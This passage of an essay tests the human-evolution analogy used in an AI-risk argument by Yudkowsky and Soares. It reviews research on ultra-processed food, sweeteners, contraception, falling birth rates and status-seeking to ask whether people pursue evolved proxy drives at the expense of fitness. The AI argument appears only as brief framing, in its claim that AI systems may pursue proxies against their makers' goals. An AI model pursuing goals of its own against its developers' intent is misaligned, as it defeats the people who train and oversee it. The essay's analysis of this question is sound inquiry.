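*Ultra-Processed Diets Cause Excess Calorie Intake and Weight Gain* (Hall, Ayuketah and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known trial. Twenty adults lived for 28 days on a ward at the US National Institutes of Health. They spent two weeks on an ultra-processed menu and two on an unprocessed one, in random order, and ate as much as they liked. The researchers matched the calories, sugar, fat, fibre, salt and protein offered on the two menus. People ate 508 kcal more a day on the ultra-processed menu, nearly all of it as carbohydrate and fat, according to *Ultra-processed foods consumption and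 health-related outcomes*. They gained 0.9 kg on that menu and lost 0.9 kg on the other.

The result does not show that sweetness was to blame, since both menus offered the same amount of sugar. *Time to revisit the passive overconsumption hypothesis?* reports that the participants also rated the two menus as equally pleasant and familiar. If ultra-processed food worked on people as the bottles worked on the beetles, by exaggerating a cue they already liked, the participants would probably have rated it as more pleasant.

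*Ultra-Processing or Oral Processing?* points instead to energy density and eating speed. Hall's menus matched in energy density only when drinks were counted, and people eat soft food quickly. A later trial, *Eating rate has sustained effects on energy intake from ultraprocessed diets*, tested speed directly. Both of its diets were about 95% ultra-processed, but one consisted of foods that people eat slowly and the other of foods they eat fast. People took in more energy on the fast diet over the two weeks. Some of the overeating thus seems to come from the food's texture.

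Hall's menus also differed in more than processing. *Interpreting ultraprocessed food trial evidence* notes, for example, that one included ravioli and the other baked cod, and that there was no break between the two diets. The same review describes a Japanese trial in which nine overweight men ate 813.5 kcal a day more on ultra-processed food. A trial of nine men who spent one week on each diet provides very little evidence, and the ultra-processed diet also contained much less fibre.

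Dicken and colleagues ran a longer trial, UPDATE, in more ordinary conditions. They delivered food to 55 adults in England, who spent eight weeks on an ultra-processed diet and eight weeks on a minimally processed one. Both diets followed the British government's healthy-eating guide, and people ate as much as they wanted. They lost 2.06% of their weight on the minimally processed diet and 1.05% on the ultra-processed one. Triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, fell more on the minimally processed diet, but LDL cholesterol, which raises the risk of heart disease, fell more on the ultra-processed diet. Fifty of the participants were women. The order of the diets also affected the result, and when the researchers counted only each person's first diet, the difference in weight loss rose from about 1 percentage point to 1.86.

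Before the trial, these participants got 67% of their energy from ultra-processed food, and they lost weight on a diet of better-chosen ultra-processed products. So processing seems to matter, but the mix of foods matters too. The trial somewhat supports the idea that taste keeps people on processed food. Participants rated the flavours of the minimally processed diet lower, and ten of the 12 people who dropped out did so while on that diet. The other two dropped out during the break between diets.

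### Sweeteners and hunger

Sucralose, the sweetener Yudkowsky and Soares use as an example, is made by replacing some groups of atoms in a sugar molecule with chlorine. About 40% of Americans regularly use sugar substitutes, according to a University of Southern California press release (Abrams, 2025).

Chakravartti and colleagues tested how sucralose affects hunger in 75 adults aged 18 to 35, about a third of them a healthy weight, a third overweight and a third obese. On three separate days, in random order, each person drank 300 ml of sugar water, equally sweet sucralose water or plain water. The researchers scanned their brains before each drink and twice afterwards, and asked them to rate their hunger over two hours.

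People were hungrier after sucralose than after sugar, by about 0.6 points on the rating scale, but no hungrier than after plain water. Sucralose therefore didn't increase hunger, but it failed to reduce it as sugar did. Only sugar raised their blood glucose. Blood flow in the hypothalamus, a brain region that regulates appetite, was higher after sucralose than after either sugar or water, so sweetness without energy had some effect on the brain. The team treats this blood flow as a marker of hunger, but people did not report being hungrier after sucralose than after water.

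A 2026 trial, *Brain and physiological responses to flavored waters with different sweeteners*, found no difference in the hypothalamus, and appetite changed by similar amounts after each drink. Its sugar drink contained 25 g of sugar, not the 75 g used earlier, so the earlier result may depend on comparing the sweetener with a very large dose of sugar. Drinks sweetened with stevia, a plant-based sweetener, did alter activity in brain regions related to reward.

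Other trials also give little sign that people eat more to make up for sweetness without calories. In *Sucrose reduction with maintained sweetness level lowers glycemic fluctuations and energy intake*, 32 men drank either a 10% sugar solution or a 7% solution made equally sweet with a flavouring. They consumed about 10% less energy after the drink with less sugar. *Effects of Short-Term (14-Day) Intake of Sucrose and Non-Caloric Sweeteners* compared two weeks each of sugar, saccharin and stevia, and found no significant difference in glucose regulation.

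Sweeteners' long-term effects on weight are less clear. According to Chakravartti and colleagues' summary of earlier research, observational studies associate sweeteners with weight gain, while randomised trials find neutral or beneficial effects. People who are already gaining weight may switch to diet drinks, which could explain the association. But Francesco Branca, the World Health Organization's nutrition director, says in ConfectioneryNews' *Do sweeteners increase appetite?* (2025) that replacing sugar with sweeteners does not help people control their weight in the long term. He recommends fruit and unsweetened food instead.

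Unlike the invented eater, real people don't starve when they have a calorie-free sweet drink, because several mechanisms control eating and a sweetener satisfies only one of them. Sucralose activates the sweet receptor, but the gut and the blood later provide signals about energy, so a person who has had only sucralose stays hungry and eats something else.

### Harm to health and loss of fitness

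Illness can shorten a person's life without reducing the number of descendants they leave. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a woman has two children by the age of 32, and that a lifetime of sugary food kills her at 60 instead of 80. Her inclusive fitness falls only if she would have helped relatives have or raise more children in those 20 years. If her help would have given her children 0.1 more surviving children between them, her loss is 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05, because she is related to her children by 1/2. If the same diet had made it so hard for her to conceive that she had one child instead of two, her loss would be 1, or 20 times as much. Diabetes and heart disease mostly come after people have had their children, so selection acts weakly on these diseases.

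Effects in early adulthood therefore matter most. Obesity can disrupt ovulation and delay conception, and this is the most plausible way a modern diet could lower fitness. But obesity has many causes besides sugar, and a couple who take a year longer to conceive may still have the number of children they wanted.

*A Critical Review of the Science on "Highly" Processed Food Intake* describes a trial in which Preston and colleagues studied metabolic and reproductive health in 43 men with an average age of about 26. The men spent three weeks on a diet that was 77% ultra-processed and three weeks on one with almost no ultra-processed food. They consumed similar amounts of energy on both diets, but lost weight on the less processed one and had no significant change in weight on the other. Such a trial can detect changes in the body that bear on fertility, but cannot show whether the men will have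 fewer children. The other trials of ultra-processed food have had about 10 to 55 participants and lasted two days to eight weeks, according to *Ultra-processed foods and cardiometabolic risk*.

Researchers do not know which diet is best for fertility, even among foragers. Hadza men eat higher-quality food in camp than women do, but women eat far more often. *Sex differences in Hadza eating frequency by food type* does not establish which pattern better maintains fecundity, the ability to have children.

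Nearly everyone in a rich country can also get cheap sugar, whether they like it a lot or a little. Because fitness is relative, cheap sugar makes a sweet tooth a disadvantage only if people with gene variants for a stronger liking now leave fewer descendants than people without them. None of these trials measured that.

People who make the AI argument often overlook this distinction. Soares says our ancestors ate healthily, and Spencer Greenberg, who interviews him, adds that tasty modern food makes people more likely to die. Both points may be right, but natural selection did not favour health or long life as such. The food case supports the fourth premise's claim that people used new technology to pursue an old goal, but it only weakly supports the claim that they did so at the expense of fitness.

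Sucralose separates sweetness from energy more completely than any other food. It would have been a bad choice for a hungry forager, but someone who already eats too much probably loses no fitness by drinking it and may gain a little.

### Working against the appetite

People can also notice that an appetite is harming them and act against it. They go on diets, and they persuade governments to tax sugary drinks. Britain's levy, in force since 2018, depends on how much sugar a drink contains, so a manufacturer can avoid it by replacing sugar with sweetener. Here people deliberately separate sweetness from calories to limit the harm from abundance.

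Drugs such as semaglutide reduce appetite by imitating GLP-1, a hormone that the gut releases after a meal. They produce part of the feeling of having eaten without the meal, which is roughly the reverse of a sweetener providing the taste of food without the energy.

Knowledge and good intentions alone have had limited success in improving diets. Dicken and colleagues note that fewer than 0.1% of British adults follow all of the government's dietary recommendations, and that nearly two-thirds are overweight or obese. Their participants did better when someone else chose the food and delivered it free. After eight weeks on either diet, they reported more control over their cravings than before, and the improvement was larger on the minimally processed food.

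Hardly anyone does this to have more descendants, though. People diet to live longer, feel better or look attractive, and those who have finished having children have as much reason to diet as those who haven't started. When people resist sugar, it is usually because another evolved proxy drive outweighs their appetite for it, not because they want to increase their genetic fitness.

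## Sexual desire, contraception and falling birth rates

The evidence on food leaves it unclear whether sweeteners and cheap sugar have lowered anyone's fitness. Contraception is a more direct test because it changes the number of children people have. Hunger limits the effect of sucralose, but couples who use a condom get no comparable feeling when they fail to conceive, and their desire returns as usual whether or not a child follows.

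Birth rates in much of Europe fell long before anyone could buy a reliable contraceptive. AI researchers tend to give a shorter account, in which humans kept their desire for sex, invented contraception and then stopped having many children. These things all happened, but in a different order.

### When wanting sex was enough

A young couple who regularly have sex without contraception have roughly a one-in-five chance of conceiving each month. About 85% of such couples conceive within a year, rather than the 93% expected if every couple had exactly that chance, because some couples are much less fertile than others. Pregnancy and long breastfeeding suppress ovulation, so births usually come a few years apart. A woman who has her first child at 20 and another every three and a half years will have six by 38. Women in populations that do not limit births have about six children on average,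 although the number varies widely between populations.

People did not need to want a child in order to have one and raise it. Most female mammals mate only around ovulation, but women can desire sex at any point in their cycle, and neither partner can easily tell when ovulation occurs. Couples who had sex often would therefore have it on fertile days too. Once a baby was born, tenderness towards small children gave its parents a reason to look after it.

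Desire also guided people to suitable partners through visible signs of age and health, such as skin texture in Symons's example. Make-up can now imitate some of these signs, and contraceptives leave them all in place while removing the fertility they used to indicate.

People have probably known for a very long time that sex leads to babies. Knowing this gave them a reason to look for ways to avoid pregnancy, but it did not make them want sex any less.

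### From withdrawal to the pill

Egyptian medical texts from nearly four thousand years ago recommend substances for women to place in the vagina before sex, including one containing honey. The Book of Genesis tells of Onan, who withdrew before ejaculating to avoid fathering a child. Women also prolonged breastfeeding to delay the next pregnancy, and some ended unwanted pregnancies.

The condom began as a protection against disease. In the sixteenth century the Italian anatomist Gabriele Falloppio recommended a linen sheath to prevent syphilis. Shops in eighteenth-century London sold expensive sheaths made of animal gut. Manufacturers switched to vulcanised rubber in the mid-nineteenth century and to latex in the twentieth, and condoms became cheap enough for most people in industrial countries.

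In 1960 American regulators approved Enovid, the first contraceptive pill. Its synthetic hormones stop the ovaries from releasing an egg. A woman takes it well before sex and does not need her partner's cooperation. Unlike withdrawal and condoms, it prevents pregnancy without reducing either partner's pleasure.

The older methods still had a large effect on family size. An estimated 20% of American couples who rely on withdrawal conceive within a year, compared with about 13% of those who use condoms and 7% of those who use the pill. A couple with a 20% chance of conceiving each year would wait about five years on average for a pregnancy, compared with about five months at a 20% chance each month. Withdrawal is a poor way to avoid ever having another child, but it can easily mean a family of three instead of seven.

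Between 900 million and a billion women now use contraception or have partners who do, by United Nations estimates, and female sterilisation is the most common method. Sex and conception are still far from fully separated, since around half of pregnancies worldwide are unintended, according to *The "real fertility crisis"?* (Nater, 2025), written for the campaign group Population Connection. Some governments now want people to use less contraception. China has charged a 13% tax on condoms since 1 January 2026, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Fécondité mondiale* (2026).

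### Birth rates in 2024 to 2026

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have if she gave birth at the current rate for each age. In South Korea in 2025, for example, there were 21.2 births per 1,000 women aged 25 to 29, 73.1 per 1,000 aged 30 to 34, and 52.1 per 1,000 aged 35 to 39, according to The Korea Times' *Korea's births rise 6.7% to 254,300 in 2025* (2026). A woman spends five years in each group, so together they contribute 5 × (21.2 + 73.1 + 52.1) = 732 births per 1,000 women, or 0.73 per woman. Births to younger and older women bring the total to 0.80.

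The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024) puts the global fertility rate at 2.25 births per woman, down from 3.31 in 1990. The United Nations Population Fund puts it at 2.2 for 2026, according to the news report *UN agency* (2026). The rate was about 5 in 1950. About two-thirds of people now live in countries where it is below two, according to *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*.

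A population needs slightly more than two births per woman to replace itself, because some children die before they can become parents and slightly more boys than girls are born. The usual figure of 2.1 suits rich countries, but the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick put the worldwide figure at about 2.20 (Aris, 2026, *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*). If they are right, humanity is now at or just below replacement, although the UN's central projection doesn't expect this for another two decades.

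The two sides disagree partly because national figures are often lower than the UN's estimates. For the Philippines, the UN Population Fund gives 1.9 births per woman for 2026, but the country's own survey found 1.7 in 2025, down from 2.7 in 2017. In recent data from 37 countries, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick count about 1.65 million fewer births than the UN had projected.

The lowest rates are in East and Southeast Asia. Macau recorded 0.58 births per woman in 2024, and births there fell by another 20.4% in 2025, according to Lusa (2026). Taiwan's rate fell from 0.885 in 2024 to 0.695 in 2025, the sharpest drop on record, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. South Korea's rate recovered slightly, rising 0.05 in a year to 0.80, but Seoul's was only 0.63.

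Singapore's total fertility rate fell to 0.87 in 2025. At that rate, 100 residents would have 44 children and 19 grandchildren, according to Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong in Bernama's *Singapore Fertility Rate Drops To New Low In 2025* (2026). Half of the 100 are women, so each generation is 0.87 ÷ 2, or about 43.5%, of the size of the one before. The calculation assumes that the rate stays the same and that nobody migrates.

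A low birth rate in one year can understate how many children women will eventually have. If many women put off having children, births fall, then recover when they stop waiting. This is happening in South Korea, where the birth rate among women aged 25 to 29 fell from 30.6 per 1,000 in 2020 to 21.2 in 2025, while the rate among women aged 35 to 39 rose from 42.3 to 52.1. The average age at first birth there is now 33.2. Some of these women will become too old to have the children they postponed, so delay probably explains only part of the low rate.

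### The fall that began without modern contraception

French birth rates began a lasting decline in the late eighteenth century, about a hundred years before those of most other European countries. Married couples had fewer children mainly by withdrawing or by having sex less often. Elsewhere in western Europe, births had long stayed below the biological maximum because women married late, often in their mid-twenties, and a sizeable minority never married.

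From about 1870, couples in much of Europe began to limit births within marriage. By the early 1930s, birth rates in England, Germany and Sweden were below replacement, nearly thirty years before the pill. Shops sold rubber condoms by then, but many couples still relied on withdrawal and abstinence.

*Rethinking the Fertility Transition in Rural Aragón (Spain) Using Height Data* traces the fall in birth rates in a small rural area of Spain. Couples there stopped having children once they had enough, and shorter parents, who were typically poorer, were more likely to stop. The researchers think tight household budgets may have been reason enough. This suggests that poor rural couples could reduce their fertility if they wanted to, without waiting for the middle classes to do so first or for a new contraceptive.

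Abstinence and withdrawal are hard to reconcile with the simple story about sexual desire. A couple who use the pill satisfy the drive without conceiving, whereas a couple who abstain frustrate it because something else matters more to them. For much of the European decline in birth rates, then, people kept their families small by giving up the pleasure that is supposed to have led them astray.

In the 1960s, Romania's government under Nicolae Ceaușescu suddenly banned abortion, which many women had relied on to limit the size of their families. *Downside of Fertility* lists the ban among policies that caused a spike in births but no sustained increase. Couples who still wanted small families evidently found other ways to have them.

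Governments have also pushed birth rates down. In the 1970s, before its one-child policy, China urged people to marry later, wait at least four years between births and have no more than two or three children. The economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2026) describes a study in which Babiarz and colleagues compared birth rates among around 400,000 rural women before and after this earlier policy. They found that it reduced the total fertility rate by almost one birth per woman, about 30.6% of the whole decline in China's fertility. Most of the decline therefore had other causes, even though the government put heavy pressure on couples.

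Better contraception may still have sped up the worldwide decline after 1960. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick used a statistical model to separate the trend shared by 236 countries' birth rates from changes specific to each country. The shared trend peaked in 1978 and has fallen since. Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) links this turning point to birth control, which would have taken years to spread after its invention.

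### Why people came to want fewer children

One explanation is that fewer children died. If a third of children die before adulthood, a couple who want two grown children need about three births, and more if they want to be fairly sure of having two. When nearly all children survive, two births are enough. Kaplan, Hooper and colleagues describe a biological version of this reasoning. A mother has limited time and energy, and the death of a child frees some of both for another child, so fewer deaths mean fewer replacement births.

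Finnish records fit this account well. *Maternal Risk of Breeding Failure Remained Low throughout the Demographic Transitions* covers a hundred years in which Finnish women began to have smaller families. Throughout that time, the average mother had about two children who went on to have children of their own, so by that measure the fall in births did not reduce her reproductive success. But falling mortality cannot explain why birth rates then kept dropping to 1.3 or 0.8 children per woman, since where almost no children die, a couple with one child will have about one adult descendant in the next generation.

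Another explanation is that each child became more expensive to raise well. The anthropologist Hillard Kaplan and his co-authors have developed this idea in the most detail. In a foraging society, extra food helps a woman conceive again sooner, so resources turn into births almost automatically. In an economy where wages depend on education, parents can spend any amount on a child's skills, and they can also spend the money on themselves. *An Evolutionary Approach to Below Replacement Fertility* (Kaplan, Lancaster and colleagues, 2002) argues that this led people to delay having children and to have fewer. It attributes the later fall below two children to further technological changes. Jobs came to require more schooling, women could earn more outside the home, which made raising children costlier, and birth control became more efficient.

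There is good evidence that children in small families do better. In Aragón, the children of couples who limited their families grew taller on average. In Sweden, *Sibling Configuration Predicts Individual and Descendant Socioeconomic Success* (Lawson, Makoli and Goodman, 2013) studied more than 10,000 people born between 1915 and 1929, and all their descendants. It cites earlier findings that people with many siblings do worse on school tests, leave education earlier and earn less, and that their descendants are also at a disadvantage. Parents who have many children may differ from other parents in ways that also affect schooling, so family size may not cause the whole difference.

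Small families may also have spread as a custom, as people who saw relatives and neighbours with two children came to think of two as normal. The European Fertility Project at Princeton University found that neighbouring regions with a common language or religion often began to limit births at about the same time, even when one was industrial and the other agricultural. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* discusses this kind of explanation alongside several others, including "adaptive lag", the view that selection never shaped people to choose the best number of children and that modern contraception has cut the link between sex and reproduction. Adaptive lag is closest to the lesson AI researchers draw from the human case. It explains how people can have sex without having children, but not why French villagers began limiting their families in the 1780s.

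The latest declines are hard to fit into any of these accounts. According to Aris's summary, Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick considered income, housing costs, childcare, women's education and the growth of cities, and found that none explained the pattern. Birth rates are falling fastest in low- and middle-income countries and among poorer and less educated women. Tokyo has a higher birth rate than Mexico City or Bogotá, as Thompson notes in *The Global Fertility Crisis Is Worse Than You Probably Think*. Government spending has not reversed the trend either. South Korea is said to have spent nearly 270 billion dollars over sixteen years to encourage births. Many of the individual payments are small, though. China pays about 500 dollars a year for each child under three, far less than a child costs.

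Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick suggest that modern life makes it harder to have a third child and easier to have none. They call this a conjecture, and it is too broad to test easily. They observe more specifically that because women have whole numbers of children, a fall from 1.8 to 1.3 children per woman requires only that half of women have one fewer child. Small changes in custom or cost can therefore produce large changes in the national rate.

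### Whether small families pay off later

A small family could still be good for fitness if its advantages lasted. Children with better schooling might become richer and have more surviving children, and after a few generations a couple who had two children could have more descendants than a couple who had four. If four children have an average of 1.8 children each, their parents have 7.2 grandchildren. To match that, the children in a two-child family would need to have an average of 3.6 each.

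Kaplan and his co-authors tested this among men in Albuquerque, New Mexico. Their study, published in 1995, compared how many children and grandchildren more than 750 men had. If small families served fitness, having children beyond a certain number would not have led to more grandchildren, and most men would have stopped near that number. Instead, men with more children had more grandchildren, even though children from large families had less education and lower incomes. Investing more in each child therefore improved the children's schooling and pay but did not produce enough extra grandchildren to make up for having fewer children.

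Two generations may be too short a time for inherited wealth to have its full effect. In 2012 Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson published a study of about 14,000 Swedes born between 1915 and 1929, the group that Lawson and colleagues later used in their work on siblings. The study tracked the school results, education, income and reproduction of their descendants. According to the Royal Society's summary, *Small family size increases the wealth of descendants but reduces evolutionary success*, the descendants of people who had few children were more successful for up to four generations, but there were fewer of them in the long term. The economic benefit was greatest in families that were already well off, where the theory that having fewer children eventually leads to more descendants should have worked best.

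Both studies found that, in ordinary conditions, people who had fewer children lowered their long-run number of descendants. Having fewer children could still have a delayed benefit if wealth protects a family line mainly in disasters. This is hard to test, and Sweden had no famine or war on its territory in those generations.

A hundred years of records on Finnish mothers support the same conclusion. At most family sizes below ten, mothers who had more children also had more who went on to reproduce. At very large family sizes, this advantage disappeared in some decades. So although the average mother had about two children who reproduced throughout the period, a typical mother could have had more such children by having a larger family.

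Investing in children could once serve fitness. *When fecundity does not equal fitness* uses eighteenth- and nineteenth-century church registers to follow Finnish families over three generations, before modern healthcare. It reports evidence of a trade-off between how many children a woman had and how well those children survived and reproduced. When a neglected child was likely to die, parents who cared well for fewer children could leave more descendants. Parents who feel the same concern today may put the extra effort into paying university fees, which does far less to increase the number of grandchildren. On this reading, parental investment is also a proxy drive that no longer tracks fitness.

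According to *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, behavioural ecologists, who study how behaviour affects survival and reproduction, had assumed, without testing it, that people in industrial countries do not maximise fitness, because they have so few children. They had therefore studied these people less than small-scale societies. The direct tests matter because low birth rates alone cannot rule out that having fewer children leads to more descendants in later generations. With these tests, low birth rates are much stronger evidence than eating habits that people use new tools at the expense of fitness.

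### Pornography as another substitute

Pornography is closer to the jewel beetles' bottles than contraception is, because the viewer responds to a picture and needs no partner. Images alone can be rewarding to other primates too. In an experiment published in 2005 by Robert Deaner, Amit Khera and Michael Platt, male rhesus monkeys gave up some juice to look at pictures of females' hindquarters.

It is harder to show that pornography reduces births. Michael Malcolm and George Naufal (2014) found in American survey data that young men who used internet pornography were less likely to be married than those who did not. Using statistical methods meant to separate cause from correlation, they concluded that pornography lowered marriage rates. But single men have more reason to use pornography, and such methods depend on assumptions that are difficult to check.

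The timing suggests that pornography's effect on births is small. Japan and much of western Europe fell below replacement in the 1970s, about twenty years before people had the internet at home. Couples who want two children also need very little sex to have them. With a one-in-five chance of conceiving each month, each pregnancy takes around five months of trying. Pornography would therefore have to reduce births mainly by keeping people from forming couples. Fewer people are marrying in several of the countries with the lowest birth rates, including Taiwan and Singapore, but this has many possible causes, and there is little evidence that pornography is an important one.

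### How much of the fall is due to each cause

Birth rates fell from about six children per woman to about two because people could satisfy sexual desire without having children and also wanted other things more than large families. The fall depended on both causes together, so it cannot be divided into a part due to each. Couples who want six children will have large families even with free contraceptive pills, and couples who want two will have more if they keep having sex and cannot prevent births.

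History suggests that birth rates fell mostly because people put other goals, such as a better life for the children they already had, a career, comfort or status, ahead of having more children. England, Germany and Sweden had gone from large families to fewer than two children per woman by the 1930s, largely without contraceptive methods that left sex unaffected. People can therefore get most of the way from six children to two when they want to, though their sex lives suffer somewhat. Romania's experience suggests that taking away a method raises births only until couples find another.

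Modern contraception lets people avoid pregnancy while giving up much less sexual pleasure than they once had to. This probably let small families spread faster and to more countries than they otherwise would have, and it prevented many unplanned births. Its effect may be greatest on whether people have any children at all. Many people who want to be parents are satisfied with two children, but those unsure about having any no longer have to give up sex or risk a pregnancy while they decide. In Europe before the pill, such people would often have had a child by accident. Since around half of pregnancies are still unintended, better contraception could lower birth rates further even if nobody's wishes changed.

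Very few people who use contraception are fooled by a substitute, as the beetles were by glass. They know what sex leads to without contraception, and they choose to satisfy one proxy drive while following others. This is closer to what Soares means when he says that people trade fitness off against things they value more. The usual comparison with AI obscures the difference by making the sex drive look like the beetles' response to glass.

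## Status-seeking in modern institutions

Many couples limited their families to pursue a career or to give the children they already had a better start. Both aims draw on the desire for status, another proxy drive that natural selection favoured. People in rich countries still seek status, often in ways unknown to foragers, and in at least one such country men with high incomes still have more children than men with low incomes. Status therefore fits the argument about AI less easily than food or sex does.

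### Dominance and prestige

*Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) defines status as a person's relative access to whatever the members of a group compete for, particularly one another's deference or admiration. People can gain it through dominance, the ability to harm others, or through prestige, the ability to benefit them. Others give way to a man who wins fights because they fear him, and to a skilled hunter because they hope for a share of his meat. Dominance and prestige are hard to separate in practice, since a strong man is also a useful ally. Prestige matters more among humans than among other primates because people depend heavily on one another to get food and raise children, and because they often unite against anyone who tries to rule by force.

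Among the Tsimane of Amazonian Bolivia, men who could win physical confrontations had more children within marriage than other men their age, according to *The Tsimane Health and Life History Project*. Prestigious men also had more children, and fewer of those children died. Both groups had more affairs. Prestigious men married women who had started having children earlier, which seems to be the strongest link between status and fitness there. Some of their prestige came from hunting and public speaking, but some came from skill in dealing with markets and town life, which their ancestors never needed.

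### Status and descendants in 33 societies

Von Rueden and Jaeggi combined 288 statistical results from 46 studies to estimate how much status raises men's reproductive success. They left out industrial societies to limit the effects of contraception, modern medicine and the custom of small families. The studies measured status by a man's physical strength or size, hunting skill, wealth or political influence.

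The overall association between status and reproductive success was 0.19, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.09 to 0.31. At this size, the figure is practically the same as a correlation, where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. If the men of a village raised five children on average, with a standard deviation of three (invented numbers), a man one standard deviation above average in status would raise about 0.19 × 3 = 0.57 more children than average. Status would account for less than 4% of the variance in the number of children men raise, but selection can act on small advantages if they last for many generations.

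The overall figure combines several outcomes, and the results differed between societies where some men have more than one wife (polygyny) and societies where none do.

| Outcome | Association with status, polygynous societies | Association with status, monogamous societies |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving children | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Births | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Mating success, such as number of wives or affairs | 0.20 | 0.13 |
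| Lower death rate among children | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Wife's age, birth spacing or productivity | 0.00 | 0.15 |

The number of surviving children is the measure closest to fitness, and its association with status was about a third weaker under monogamy. Status seems to have helped men father children more than it helped those children survive.

The analysis did not find that status mattered less among foragers, many of whom live in fairly equal groups without chiefs, than among people with herds or land. The association was 0.18 among foragers, 0.17 among people who grow crops in small gardens, 0.18 among farmers with ploughs and draught animals, and 0.29 among herders. The herders' figure came from only 15 results and did not differ significantly from the others.

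For other primates the association was 0.80 on the same scale, equivalent to an ordinary correlation of about 0.66. The comparison is rough because that figure relates a male's rank to his mating success, not to his surviving young. Still, status was probably a much weaker predictor of fitness for men than for males of many other primate species.

Societies also vary widely around these averages. Among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, warriors had more surviving children than other men, but among the Waorani, who live in a similar way, they did not. Living foragers are an imperfect guide to the distant past. A correlation cannot show that status came first, because a man with many children may gain allies and influence through them. The results concern having status rather than wanting it, and a man who craves it but never gets it may leave no more descendants than anyone else.

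All these results are about men. Smith, in *Status effects on men's reproductive success*, a commentary on the analysis, observes that people seek status in all human groups, and that this is particularly evident among men. Tsimane women compete less openly than men, but the competition matters as much to them.

### Wealth and children in rich countries

In societies before industrialisation, richer people generally had more surviving children. When birth rates began to fall, high-status families were the first to have fewer, and through most of the twentieth century the rich and well educated had smaller families than the poor. In *Social versus reproductive success* (1986), Vining presented this as a challenge to sociobiology, the study of social behaviour as a product of evolution. If people exploit favourable conditions to spread their genes, those with the most wealth and ability should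 have the most children, but in modern urban societies they had the fewest. The exception was people who had their children between 1935 and 1960, when birth rates were rising. Vining pointed out that sociobiologists most often cited this group to support their theory.

*Cultural and reproductive success in industrial societies* (Pérusse, 1993) studied the link between status and reproduction using data on the sex lives and children of a representative sample of French-Canadian men. Status did not predict how many children a man had. However, it accounted for as much as 62% of the variation in an estimate of how many he might have had without contraception, which Pérusse based on how often the men had sex. He concluded that status would still bring men more children if contraception and monogamy did not prevent it.

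The 62% figure is the highest he reported, and it describes hypothetical children. *A meta-analysis of the association between male dimorphism and fitness outcomes* explains that later studies of industrial countries often use numbers of sexual partners in the same way, because contraception has weakened the link between sex and births. Such measures can show that a trait still helps men find partners, but not that it still raises fitness.

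Registers that cover a whole population provide a better test. Kolk (2022), in *The relationship between life-course accumulated income and childbearing*, used records of everyone born in Sweden between 1940 and 1970, except people who emigrated or died early. He added up each person's yearly income from age 20 to as late as 60. Studies of income at a single age can mislead because a medical student and a shop assistant may earn similar amounts at 25 but very different amounts at 50.

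Men with higher incomes had more children in every group studied. The poorest men averaged fewer than 1.5 children, and better-off men averaged well over two. Among the highest earners, men born in 1940 averaged close to 3.5 children and those born later about 2.5. Much of the difference came from childlessness, since childless men had the lowest incomes.

Among women, the pattern reversed over time. Of those born in 1940, women with very low incomes had the most children. Of those born in 1960, the poorest had the fewest children, and those with incomes somewhat above the middle had the most. Swedish women born in 1970 who had two children by age 42 had earned more from work than childless women, although they had spent an average of more than two years away from their jobs.

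Fitness is relative, so a rich Swede with 2.3 children has higher fitness than a poor one with 1.4, even if both would once have had six. For Swedish men born in these decades, high status goes with higher fitness, at least as far as the next generation. In the Swedish families described earlier, by contrast, small family size made descendants richer but fewer. Pérusse's finding also differs, though his sample came from another country and he measured status differently.

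Kolk's results do not show that higher income causes people to have more children, because men who want large families may work harder and women may prefer men with good prospects. Sweden also gives working parents unusual support, including subsidised childcare and parental leave that replaces most of a parent's wages. In N-IUSSP's *Income and fertility*, Kolk cites similar findings from the United States and Finland and speculates that the pattern will spread.

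Even the richest Swedish men use very little of their wealth to have more children. Sultans and emperors used their power to control access to many women, and common Y chromosomes, which pass from father to son, trace back to rulers such as Genghis Khan. Rich men today could afford to raise far more than 2.5 children, but hardly any do. Seeking status still increases fitness slightly, but people who gain status mostly use what it brings them for other things.

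### Schools, careers, rankings and followers

Modern institutions offer status that takes years to acquire. Long schooling is the clearest case, because it occupies the years in which people can most easily have children. The woman in the earlier calculation had her first child at 20 and had six by 38. If she instead studies and establishes herself in a profession before having her first child at 34, she will have two by 38 with the same spacing between births.

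Because status is a rank, extra effort by everyone may leave no one better off. Suppose ten graduates compete for one post and the employer chooses the best qualified. If all ten study for two more years, the same person will probably get the post, two years later. Yet none of them could safely have stopped studying while the others continued. A couple who want a third child may face the same difficulty if they can't afford both the child and the tutors that other parents at the school are paying for.

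The career disadvantages of having children fall mainly on women. In Finland and Sweden, women born in 1974–75 had earned 32% and 29% less than men by age 44, according to *Gendered Relationship of Childbearing with Earnings Accumulated by Midlife*, and the gap depended strongly on whether they had children. Together with Kolk's figures, this suggests that a Swedish mother need not earn less than childless women but still tends to earn less than men. Children can therefore lower the status of a woman who measures her position by her salary.

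Rankings and online followings widen the competition for status. In a foraging band, a person might be the best singer or tracker anyone there had ever met. A musician or streamer now competes with everyone who can post a recording, and most who try will fail. But even a small online following provides a constantly updated count of admirers, without the shared food, help in sickness or possible marriages that a good name brought in a small community. Such a following clearly resembles a supernormal stimulus, although a few people earn a living from theirs. Online followings may also reduce the number of children people have, but this is only a plausible inference.

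In *We Moderns Are Status-Mad*, the economist Robin Hanson offers a more ambitious explanation for why people pursue status so hard. He supposes that people judge their standing in a large community partly by their absolute wealth. Until the industrial revolution, average wealth differed little between societies over the long run, so a person who felt rich usually did rank high. Economic growth then made almost everyone rich by the old standard, and people began to behave as though they were near the top. Someone near the top could end up with more descendants by having fewer children at first and investing in accomplishments, if a son or daughter then became a king or queen.

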